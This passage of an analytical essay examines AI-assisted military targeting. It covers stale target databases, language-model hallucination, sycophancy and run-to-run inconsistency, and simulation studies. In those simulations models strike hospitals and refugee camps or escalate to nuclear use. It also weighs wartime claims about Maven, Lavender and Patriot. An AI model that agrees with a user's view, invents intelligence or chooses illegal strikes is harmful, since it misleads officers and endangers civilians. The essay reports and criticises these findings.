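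| Alert | Targets flagged | Civilian sites among them | Time to recheck all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record is more than five years old | 600 | 9 | 1,200 hours |
| Building has changed since the last update | 50 | 8 | 100 hours |

A commander who ignores all 600 age warnings will be right about 591 targets and strike nine civilian sites. After a few dozen harmless warnings, ignoring the next one will feel like good judgement. The alert for changed buildings finds almost as many errors with a twelfth of the work, so a staff under pressure is much more likely to act on it. CNN's sources did not say how many Iranian targets carried warnings. If most did, a senior officer's approval was a weak safeguard, because one officer cannot recheck hundreds of files. The decision to bypass the warnings is much harder to defend if only a few targets carried them.

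The default for old targets also matters. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, a senior officer could approve an old target without new evidence. A stricter system would keep the target off the list until someone had attached a recent image and signed for it. This would take time and might let some real military targets escape, so a commander would want an exception for urgent cases. A naval building that had stood in the same place for over a decade could not escape during the delay, but planners who wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond may still have thought it had to be hit on the first day.

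Finding one bad record is useful mainly if staff then look for others like it. Hamre said that in 1999 the Pentagon began almost immediately to look for ways to avoid similar mistakes in the rest of the campaign. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that after Minab the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit. But Cohen's sources said that while strikes on Iran continued, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. They also said that by early July it had not asked the DIA for the detailed review of imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. An American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review and that the two could not happen at once. Either way, the lessons apparently did not reach many of the people approving new targets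 from the same database.

Automated checks would have their own weaknesses in a long war. An enemy who knew that the Americans consulted public maps could register a fictitious school at a base's address or paint a playground on its parade ground. If software removed every such site from the target list, the trick would protect the base. Flagging the site for review instead is harder to exploit, but it leaves the final check to an analyst, who needs a recent image, access to the other databases and enough time to use them.

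## Do language models bring failures that earlier aids did not have?

The false records behind the Belgrade and Minab strikes existed before any software read them. A language model can also add a false statement to a correct file. How much this matters depends on how often it happens, how easily an officer can notice it, and how many mistakes the officer would have made without the model.

### How a language model goes wrong

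A rule-based aid accepts only the inputs its programmers planned for. If an officer types a question into a field meant for map coordinates, the program rejects it with an error message, so the officer knows to stop. A language model accepts any text and will nearly always produce an answer, even to a kind of question that nobody has tested. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Its prose is fluent whether or not the content is right, which makes a wrong answer look much like a correct one.

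Language models can invent facts, for example by citing an intelligence report that doesn't exist. Researchers call this "hallucination". Models can also show "sycophancy", a tendency to agree with the user's view. An officer who asks for evidence that a convoy is carrying missiles may get a more confident answer than one who asks what the convoy is carrying. Models can also be sensitive to wording, giving different answers to two questions with the same meaning.

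Earlier aids could also produce definite but wrong outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) describes how the Pentagon measured progress in Vietnam by "body count". The statistics were precise but misleading because units exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors. In 2003, the Patriot system displayed a false missile symbol that was just as definite. Investigators could trace the error in both cases to bad data or a bad rule. When a language model invents a report, there may be no bad input to find, and asking again may not reproduce the mistake.

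### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeat their own answers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and has five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and added sentences to make 9,514 questions, then asked eight models each question five times, shuffling the options every time.

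A model's five answers to a crisis question all matched only 43% of the time. On about a third of the questions, at least two of the five answers differed from the most common one. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a milder option in others. An officer who asked once would have seen none of this variation. Shuffling the options may explain some of it, although the models showed only a slight preference for any position in the list.

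Google's Gemini was the most consistent model, with full agreement on 72% of crisis questions, but it chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Asking a model the same question several times can therefore reveal whether its answer is stable, but not whether it is sound. No human experts answered the questions, so the study cannot show whether five officers would have agreed more often.

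When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear answers rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models. An officer might also respond to a threat to national survival, so this is weak evidence of a fault. A recommendation that changes with the language of reasoning is harder to justify. Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent (*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

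### Models and officers on the same battles

Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis compared three models with six military officers (two second lieutenants, two captains and two colonels) in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025). Everyone analysed ten battle scenarios that omitted names, dates and places, so that the models could not just recall the history. The researchers checked each answer against 30 facts per battle. In the table, precision is the share of a participant's scored statements that were correct, recall is the share of the 30 facts the participant found, and F1 combines the two.

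| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better captain | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 1 h 21 min |
| Colonels (average) | 0.915 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 1 h 1 min |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.874 | 55 sec |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.865 | 2 min 27 sec |
| Other captain | 0.895 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 1 h 45 min |
| Lieutenants (average) | 0.908 | 0.802 | 0.848 | 2 h 37 min |
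| DeepSeek R1 | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.806 | 2 min 48 sec |

About 8% of Claude's scored statements were false, compared with 9% of the officers'. On this evidence, a good model makes factual mistakes about as often as an officer does and works more than 60 times faster. The officers were better at judging terrain, while Claude was better at tracing the later consequences of a decision.

Doumanas and colleagues ran each model five times but scored only the fifth run, which they found more coherent and complete. Models should not improve with practice across fresh sessions, so this choice may have overstated their performance, and it hid the variation between runs. The researchers did not test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. The scenarios came from a website for miniature wargames, and some battles presented as historical never happened, including a war between NATO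 and the Warsaw Pact in 1977. Everyone picked the right winner every time, so that question was too easy to separate good analysts from poor ones.

COA-GPT, an experimental planner that Goecks and Waytowich presented in 2024, drafts courses of action instead of analysing a battle. It combines a language model with military doctrine and revises its drafts after human feedback. Doumanas and colleagues report that it beat programs that learn by trial and error in scenarios built in the computer game StarCraft II, and came close to expert human performance. It still needed constant supervision because it invented facts. Games give clear scores, but a game that supplies accurate data cannot test whether a planner would detect an outdated map.

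### Civilian targets in a simulated air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models would choose illegal targets. In each of 90 simulations, one model played six countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each country chose three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which included strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential area.

Meta's LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in 20 of its 30 simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini-2.5 in five. LLaMA averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9. Each simulation contained 252 choices (six countries making three choices on each of 14 turns), so these strikes were about 1.4% and 0.4% of the total. Random choice would have produced 42 civilian strikes per simulation, so the models clearly avoided such targets most of the time, but any deliberate attack on civilians is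 illegal.

Estimated civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a bridge or power station, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall derived these estimates from a few historical attacks and uses them only to compare models. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no officers played the same game. A real targeting system could also leave hospitals off the menu.

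### Nuclear crises

Two studies from 2024 gave language models a reputation for aggression. Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries and found that most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models of that period are now obsolete. They included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

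Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. On each turn, the two opposing models each assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, appeared in 95% of the games. In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines.

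All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the game's random accident rule escalated it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the game then ended immediately, so the model could not respond.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes an experiment at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that had a different result. Its AI players wrote their own moves and set their own aims, and they avoided war even after one side received new nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the organisers told that side to settle a border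 dispute on its own terms. The experiment had just a few runs of each version, so it cannot establish the cause, but its results make it harder to attribute escalation to the models alone.

Both Payne's games and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues included GPT-5.2. In the benchmark, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of crisis answers. Part of the difference between the two results arises because one counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, so an independent 2% chance at each decision would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of the games. Reaching 95% of games would take a chance of about 9% per decision. The rules, the opponent and the growing crisis probably account for much of the remaining gap.

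### From playing a leader to drafting for one

In these games the model's choice took effect immediately, whereas on a military staff an officer decides what to do with the model's draft. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that Drinkall describes, is meant to draft plans and orders and test them in simulated wargames. An officer would probably delete a proposed strike on a hospital, but would find it harder to notice that a draft had left out negotiation or had presented a nuclear threat as one of three ordinary options.

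Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate this danger. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of questions, the models did so in 19% of crisis answers and 39% of the others, usually by combining options or attaching conditions. A model may therefore write a more careful plan than the one it would pick from a fixed list.

Invented facts are more relevant to staff work than simulated nuclear strikes, and how often they occur seems to depend on the task. Nobody observed any in the DASH-3 trial, where the tools worked from prepared briefing material. League and Dawson warn that invented facts are a particular problem in long sessions. They also found that France invaded Russia in 1812 in all their Napoleonic games, whatever had happened beforehand. A staff model that repeats history in this way could produce a convincing plan that does not fit the current war.

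None of these tests measured sycophancy or whether officers made better decisions after reading a model's draft. A useful experiment would give officers the same problem with different hints about what their commander believed, then measure how much the model's advice and the officers' final orders changed.

### What earlier aids could not do

Language models also have strengths that rule-based aids lacked. They can connect a weather report, a supply problem and a legal restriction even if no programmer anticipated the combination. They do not get tired, and a new version can improve many skills at once. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), by a scholar and Army reserve officer, argues that AI agents could take over routine staff work and make command posts smaller and more resilient. Military Strategy Magazine points out that such arguments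 assume language models are already suitable for military planning.

The comparison with officers supports using models as fast analysts. Doumanas and colleagues also suggest that models could stand in temporarily when commanders are killed or unavailable, but their evidence does not support this, because the participants analysed tidy scenarios and did not command anyone. Using models to write and review wargame scenarios carries much less risk, because people can correct a mistake before it affects a real operation. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) describes a Johns Hopkins project, GenWar, that uses language models in this way.

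A language model does not tire, but this is less useful for double-checking because repeated runs of one model share its biases, as copies of one detector do. League and Dawson note that repetition can therefore give a very precise but wrong answer. A second model might help if it does not make the same mistakes.

### Why test results expire

Language models are improving rapidly, so neither the failures nor the successes of old models are a good guide to new ones. Payne expected newer versions to replace the tested models soon, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they used. The same model could also behave differently with different instructions, documents or tools.

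Suppose a headquarters checks 100 of its model's drafts each week and finds no dangerous errors for three months. After 1,300 drafts, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about one in 430. If it then changes models, it has to start counting again. Five years of the same checks on an unchanged aid would cover 26,000 outputs and, if they also found no dangerous errors, lower the limit to about one in 8,700. The new model may be safer, but the headquarters has much less evidence of its safety.

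League and Dawson suggest storing models locally so that a vendor cannot update them during a study, although this could cut researchers off from the most advanced versions. A headquarters could also keep a private set of its own staff tasks and test every new model on them before switching. The tasks would have to stay private because developers might train on published ones, which would raise a model's score without making it better at the work.

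## What the figures from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran show

Armed forces have used AI-assisted command far more heavily in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran than in any trial. Nearly all the figures that officials, officers and journalists have published about its use there are for numbers of targets, staff or minutes, and only a few are about how often the targets were right.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

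Probasco reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of some 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many officers consider that cell the most efficient in American history. A research team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Probasco gives no accuracy figure with the comparison. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became.

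The two staff figures may have been counted differently. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000, which could include supporting staff elsewhere. The 2003 cell was also hunting an enemy that moved and hid, while the corps was firing at practice targets.

The claim is credible as a measure of labour saved, but it is weak evidence about staffing in a real war. The business news site Tech Brew nevertheless applied the claim to Iran, saying AI "apparently" helped cut the number of people needed there to about 20.

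### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). CSIS found a matching claim in her history of the programme, *Project Maven* (2026), where an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

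The 5,000 figure describes capacity, and "process" could mean anything from sorting a detection to preparing a strike request. Kane and Chaudhry write that the programme has accelerated targeting to 5,000 in a single day, which sounds more like a result already achieved. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that the language models speed up the steps around the decision.

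### The pace of the campaign in Iran

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced on 2 March 2026 that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The first edition of the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM) gives about 6,000 targets after 13 days, and a later edition gives more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day.

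| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Next 12 days | About 5,000 | About 420 |
| Next 25 days | About 7,000 | About 280 |

Al-Monitor (2026) cites a similar CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

The campaign was fastest on its first day, when it depended least on finding targets quickly. In Iran Watch's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine calls the attack the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning "against this particular target set". Manson accepts that Maven was in use but says in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". AI probably mattered more for targets that appeared or moved after the war began, but the official totals do not separate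 these from targets chosen in advance.

If Maven really could process 5,000 targets a day, it did not limit the campaign to about 340. The limits were more likely aircraft, weapons and the number of worthwhile targets. Croxton reports that the war showed the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around its stock of munitions over the following 90 days.

Estimates of the improvement over earlier wars also differ. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a previous limit of about 100. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They would be unlikely to describe a tenfold increase as "more than double", so the 2003 force, without Maven, probably managed well over 100 a day.

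Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the operation "leveraged" Maven to strike 13,000 targets. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* describes these as 13,000 airstrikes, and a panellist at the Council on Foreign Relations counted more than 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance". But a strike can appear on Maven's map without AI having found the target, chosen the weapon or checked the intelligence. The number of targets can also differ from the number of strikes or bombs. Caine said American forces had delivered tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance in about two days, which suggests at least ten for each target if the second day was no busier than the first.

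Another official claim is that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, helped deliver 2,000 strikes on Iran. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* says they took place over 96 hours, or 500 a day. The campaign averaged about 460 targets a day over its first 13 days, so that rate is not evidence that Grok made a difference.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

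Israel's army has used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets. Tech Brew reports that a former Israeli chief of staff said one AI system, usually taken to be the Gospel, could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. Much of this roughly 730-fold increase could come from better software or from a broader definition of a target.

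In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90% were correctly identified. They also said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

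Unlike the other wartime figures, the 90% is an estimate of precision. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. With a random sample of 300, sampling error alone would put the true number between about 2,400 and 5,000. A bigger uncertainty is that the army checked Lavender against its own files and its own definition of a militant. The officers said the system sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. Even a correct label would not establish that the person was at the address when the bomb fell, or that the strike was lawful.

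The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers were describing what they did and the army was mostly describing its rules. If officers treated the database's rankings as a target list, it functioned as one despite the army's description. The army has not released the sample, so outsiders cannot check the 90% figure or determine how staff used the system.

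### From detection to fire in Ukraine

Delta, the Ukrainian armed forces' shared battlefield map, combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people. Ukrainian officials say it shortens the time between finding a target and firing at it. The best-known figure is for a related system, GIS Arta, which assigns targets to nearby guns. The Times reported in 2022 that GIS Arta had cut the time from 20 minutes to one minute. Much of that gain probably came from sharing data and allocating guns automatically, which older rule-based software could also do, so the figure is uncertain evidence about machine learning.

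American figures from the same war have a similar problem. Manson says in the interview with Bateman that only seconds sometimes passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting to send a weapon. A shell takes about a minute to fly 20 kilometres, so this must be the time to the decision, not to the hit. It also seems to describe the fastest cases. A commander would want to know the typical time, how long the slowest tenth of cases took, and whether timing started when a sensor recorded the target or when somebody noticed it.

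The 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid calling them targets. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The Ukrainians found it easier to strike these points after they received American HIMARS rocket launchers. A rise in successful strikes at that time would therefore have been partly due to better weapons.

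### What the numbers measure

| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people instead of 2,000 | Unnamed soldiers and officials | Staff | Researchers watched one exercise |
| 5,000 targets a day | Manson, partly from an unnamed official | Capacity | Nothing |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Caine | Output | Some of the damage, but not AI's part in it |
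| 13,000 targets in 38 days | CENTCOM and Stanley | Output | Some of the damage, but not AI's part in it |
| 100 targets a day instead of 50 a year | A former Israeli chief of staff | Output | Nothing |
| 90% of Lavender's names correct | Unnamed Israeli officers | Correctness | Nothing |
| One minute instead of 20 | The Times | Speed | Nothing without the firing records |
| 267 points of interest in a day | Manson | Output | Nothing |

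Usage figures don't measure quality either. Breaking Defense reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% in a month during the Iran campaign. Peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, to roughly 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that the models process. Staff evidently found the tools useful or had orders to use them. Stanley argued that people and machines checking each other would "drastically reduce the errors", but gave no error rate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in Iran.

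The few public accuracy figures for Maven concern its image detectors and are mostly old. In Somalia, where the project first used them, more than half of their detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Manson told The Wire China that detectors trained in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines. In Ukraine their accuracy was between 10% and 30% until developers retrained them on new images. They worked poorly in snow and could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. Today's detectors are probably much better, but another war could begin in a landscape missing from their training images.

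Manson also said that the Maven team struggled to tell whether the software was better than people because it had no human baseline. In one set of tests that compared them, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The team argued in its defence that software can search areas no human staff could cover, which is a strong argument. If analysts find 84% of the vehicles in the images they open but have time for only 5% of the images, they will find about 4% of all the vehicles. Software that searches every image and finds 60% of the vehicles will find far more, but it will also produce false detections across the whole area, and somebody has to review them.

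### Review time per target

No official figure shows how long people spent on each target in Iran, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the degree of human oversight there remains unclear. Repeating the earlier review-time calculation with the reported paces can still show which of them would leave time for a proper check. A headquarters with 20 reviewers, the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' cell, would have 240 hours of review a day if each reviewer spent 12 hours a day solely on review.

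| Targets per day | Time per target with 20 reviewers | With 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 280, the later pace in Iran | 51 minutes | 8.6 hours |
| 1,000, the first day in Iran | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 5,000, Maven's reported capacity | 3 minutes | 29 minutes |

These times are upper limits. If an intelligence analyst and a lawyer each have to examine every target, each gets half the time. Staff must also review proposals they later reject. Probasco reports that army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, twenty people working without a break would have 72 seconds for each decision.

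The figure for the first day could be far too low, because staff can review planned targets long before they are struck. If the same 20 people had spread their work on the 1,000 targets over 90 days, each target would have received more than 21 hours of work. A high daily count of targets struck is therefore poor evidence of a rushed review when the target list is old, though the school at Minab shows that a target on such a list can still be wrong. The calculation is more relevant to targets that staff find and strike on the same day.

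People can also use much less time than they have. According to GZERO Media, Manson describes an artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of Maven but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" on suggested targets, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one officer's account, and accepting a detection comes before approving a strike. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers had counted six points in the decision process where people were involved. By 2023 and 2024, the software was replacing people at three of those points and leaving people as supervisors at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike, but fewer people had looked closely at the target beforehand.

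Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Manson suggests that to answer this concern, the armed forces would have to disclose how long they take over each decision and how many separate sources they use to vet each target. Judging by the Belgrade bombing, the number of sources may matter more.

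### Why deaths per strike are hard to compare

Average civilian deaths per strike depend heavily on where the strikes fall, so they may not supply the missing measure of quality. Supporters could cite a low average from one AI-assisted campaign, and critics a high one from another. In an invented example, AI doubles the deaths per strike in both open country and cities, but the AI-assisted campaign takes place mostly in open country. Its overall average could therefore be lower than that of a campaign fought without AI mostly in cities.

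| | With AI: strikes | With AI: deaths | Deaths per strike | Without AI: strikes | Without AI: deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 900 | 90 | 0.10 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| City | 100 | 200 | 2.00 | 900 | 900 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 | 0.29 | 1,000 | 905 | 0.91 |

AI made both kinds of strike twice as deadly, yet the campaign with AI has less than a third as many deaths per strike overall. The same arithmetic could make a helpful system look harmful in Gaza, where the army was bombing one of the most crowded places in the world.

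Rules of engagement also affect the average because they determine how much expected harm a commander may accept. The officers who spoke to +972 said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The army says it assesses each strike individually. If the officers are right, many civilians would have died even when Lavender identified the militant correctly. In the Iran campaign, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" at the same briefing where Caine gave the first day's total. If commanders adopt AI and loosen their rules at the same time, a rise in deaths cannot be blamed on the software alone.

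The number of deaths also depends on the weapon, since a large bomb dropped on the right building can kill the family next door, while a small missile fired at the wrong vehicle may kill only its driver. Dividing deaths by munitions instead of targets can change the result as much as the weapon does. If American forces used ten munitions per target, their deaths per munition would be a tenth of their deaths per target. A single disaster can also raise the average considerably. The deaths that Airwars counted at Minab, at least 157, would alone add about 12 deaths per 1,000 targets to the Iran average.

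Comparisons of pace need the same care. The United States and Israel reported hitting more targets in their first 100 hours in Iran than the coalition against Islamic State did in its first six months, according to an Airwars analysis quoted in Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*. The campaigns differed in their use of AI, but also in their targets. Iran had the bases, factories and air defences of a large state, many of them in known places, while Islamic State had much less fixed infrastructure and its fighters moved among civilians.

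A fairer comparison would match strikes within one campaign by location, target type, weapon and rules, then separate those where AI found or checked the target from the rest. This would require the armed forces to have recorded AI's role in each strike, which Newswav reports the United States may not be doing.

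## How well public records can test claims about combat

Congress came closest to testing a combat claim about a computerised system after the 1991 Gulf War, when it investigated how many Iraqi Scud missiles the Patriot air-defence system had destroyed. It is much simpler to determine whether an interceptor destroyed a warhead than whether an aid improved a commander's decisions, but the investigators could not do so for most engagements because the Army had not collected the data.

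### Patriot's falling success rate

During the war, officials credited Patriot with destroying every Scud it engaged. They lowered the figure several times afterwards, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*.

| When officials gave the estimate | Share of Scuds destroyed |
|---|---|
| During the war | 100% |
| In testimony to Congress after the war | 96% |
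| In later assessments | 80%, then 70% |
| By the end of the inquiry in 1992 | Up to 52%, of which 25% with high confidence |

The committee thought that many of the people who made the early claims, including the president, had probably believed them.

The Government Accountability Office examined the 70% estimate. In *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis (1992) told Congress that the estimate relied on two documents, neither of which supported it. One was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had filled in from telephone calls to keep up with events. In several entries, Patriot crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The other was a draft report by an engineer who had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia looking for damage, often after people had filled in the craters and removed the debris. One photograph of a "disabled warhead" showed a fuel tank. The engineer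 counted a warhead as destroyed unless damage had been found on the ground, even though some units had never looked for any.

Patriot's computer also misled its crews. It could detect only that a Patriot had exploded near the Scud's predicted position. It then displayed a "probable kill", even if the explosion was up to six times too far away to be likely to destroy the warhead. Scuds tended to break up as they fell, and at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched went after debris or false targets. On the first day of firing in Israel, batteries reported hits on Scuds that later exploded on the ground.

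GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of engagements. In some of these, searchers had recovered a Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as tracking data showing that a Patriot had come close. Together, these are the 25% of engagements in which the Army had high confidence of a kill.

The 9% measures how often good evidence survived, so it is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often Patriot worked. A successful interception over the sea, for example, could have left no evidence. The House committee blurred this distinction when it wrote that Patriots arguably hit "only 9 percent" of the warheads they engaged, though it accepted that the true figure might be higher. The Army made the opposite and more serious mistake of counting missing evidence of damage as evidence of success.

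To estimate Patriot's real effect, the Army needed to know how often Scuds failed when nobody fired at them. Supporters of Patriot reasonably argued, without relying on the Army's documents, that a Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive and that about 30 fell in inhabited areas of each country without causing the expected destruction. But some Scuds that no Patriot engaged also broke up and landed with warheads that failed to explode. If 40% of Scuds would have failed this way anyway, an interceptor that never hit anything would seem to have a 40% success rate.

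### The dispute over television footage

Postol (1992), a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to make up for the missing data with television footage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, Postol and a colleague had tapes of 22 or 23 of the 47 engagements. Postol identified 31 attempts to intercept a Scud, of which 24 were clear misses and two or three were hits. He found no sign that any warhead had been destroyed.

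In GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), the auditors concluded that nobody could use the footage to determine how many Scuds Patriot had hit. They relied on experts from universities, industry and the Army, and did not analyse the tapes themselves. The experts made several objections:

- Television cameras recorded 30 frames a second, while cameras at Patriot tests recorded 120 to 250. The two missiles could move up to 70 metres relative to each other during a single television image.
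- Nobody can measure the distance between two objects in the sky from one camera's footage alone.
- Broadcasters had pooled their tapes and may have spliced them, so one sequence might show parts of two engagements.

A 70-metre error from timing could make a near hit look like a miss, but it would not explain Postol's larger estimates, which had some Patriots missing by hundreds of metres and one by more than 1,800. Splicing is a more serious problem, because a measured miss distance is meaningless if the two missiles come from different engagements. The auditors had therefore rejected both the Army's main estimate and the best-known attempt to disprove it.

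### A clock error at Dhahran

Patriot had no built-in recorder during the Gulf War. American commanders had portable recorders that could have provided good data, but they chose not to use them because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data revealed the fault that later left the American barracks at Dhahran undefended.

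Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer stored numbers with only 24 binary digits. Its clock therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. To follow a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next and looked only in a small area around that point, called the range gate. As the clock error grew, the range gate moved away from the missile.

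| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

Patriot's designers had expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, moving often and running for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place and kept running. On 11 February 1991 the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grew steadily, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, but Army officials did not work out that limit.

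Engineers finished correcting an error in the Patriot's software on 16 February 1991, but the corrected version did not reach the battery at Dhahran until 26 February. On 21 February, the Patriot project office warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. A restart would have cleared the error in 60 to 90 seconds. On 25 February, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery did not fire, and the Scud hit the barracks.

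A success rate per engagement leaves out this failure because the battery did not engage the Scud. A targeting aid's record would have the same gap if its owners logged only its proposals and not the targets it failed to detect. Engineers also changed Patriot's software twice after it began engaging Scuds, so even an accurate success rate for the whole war would have averaged the results of several versions, and language models change more often than Patriot did.

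### Trucks in Laos and bombs in Iraq

Counts of destroyed targets were already unreliable in the Vietnam War. Under a programme called Igloo White, American aircraft dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos. Computers at a base in Thailand used the signals to estimate where convoys would be, and aircraft attacked them, often at night. Reconnaissance flights found few wrecks, and airmen joked that a "great Laotian truck eater" removed them before morning. A 1971 Senate subcommittee report noted that the Air Force had claimed to have destroyed far more trucks in a year than the US embassy believed there were in all of North Vietnam.

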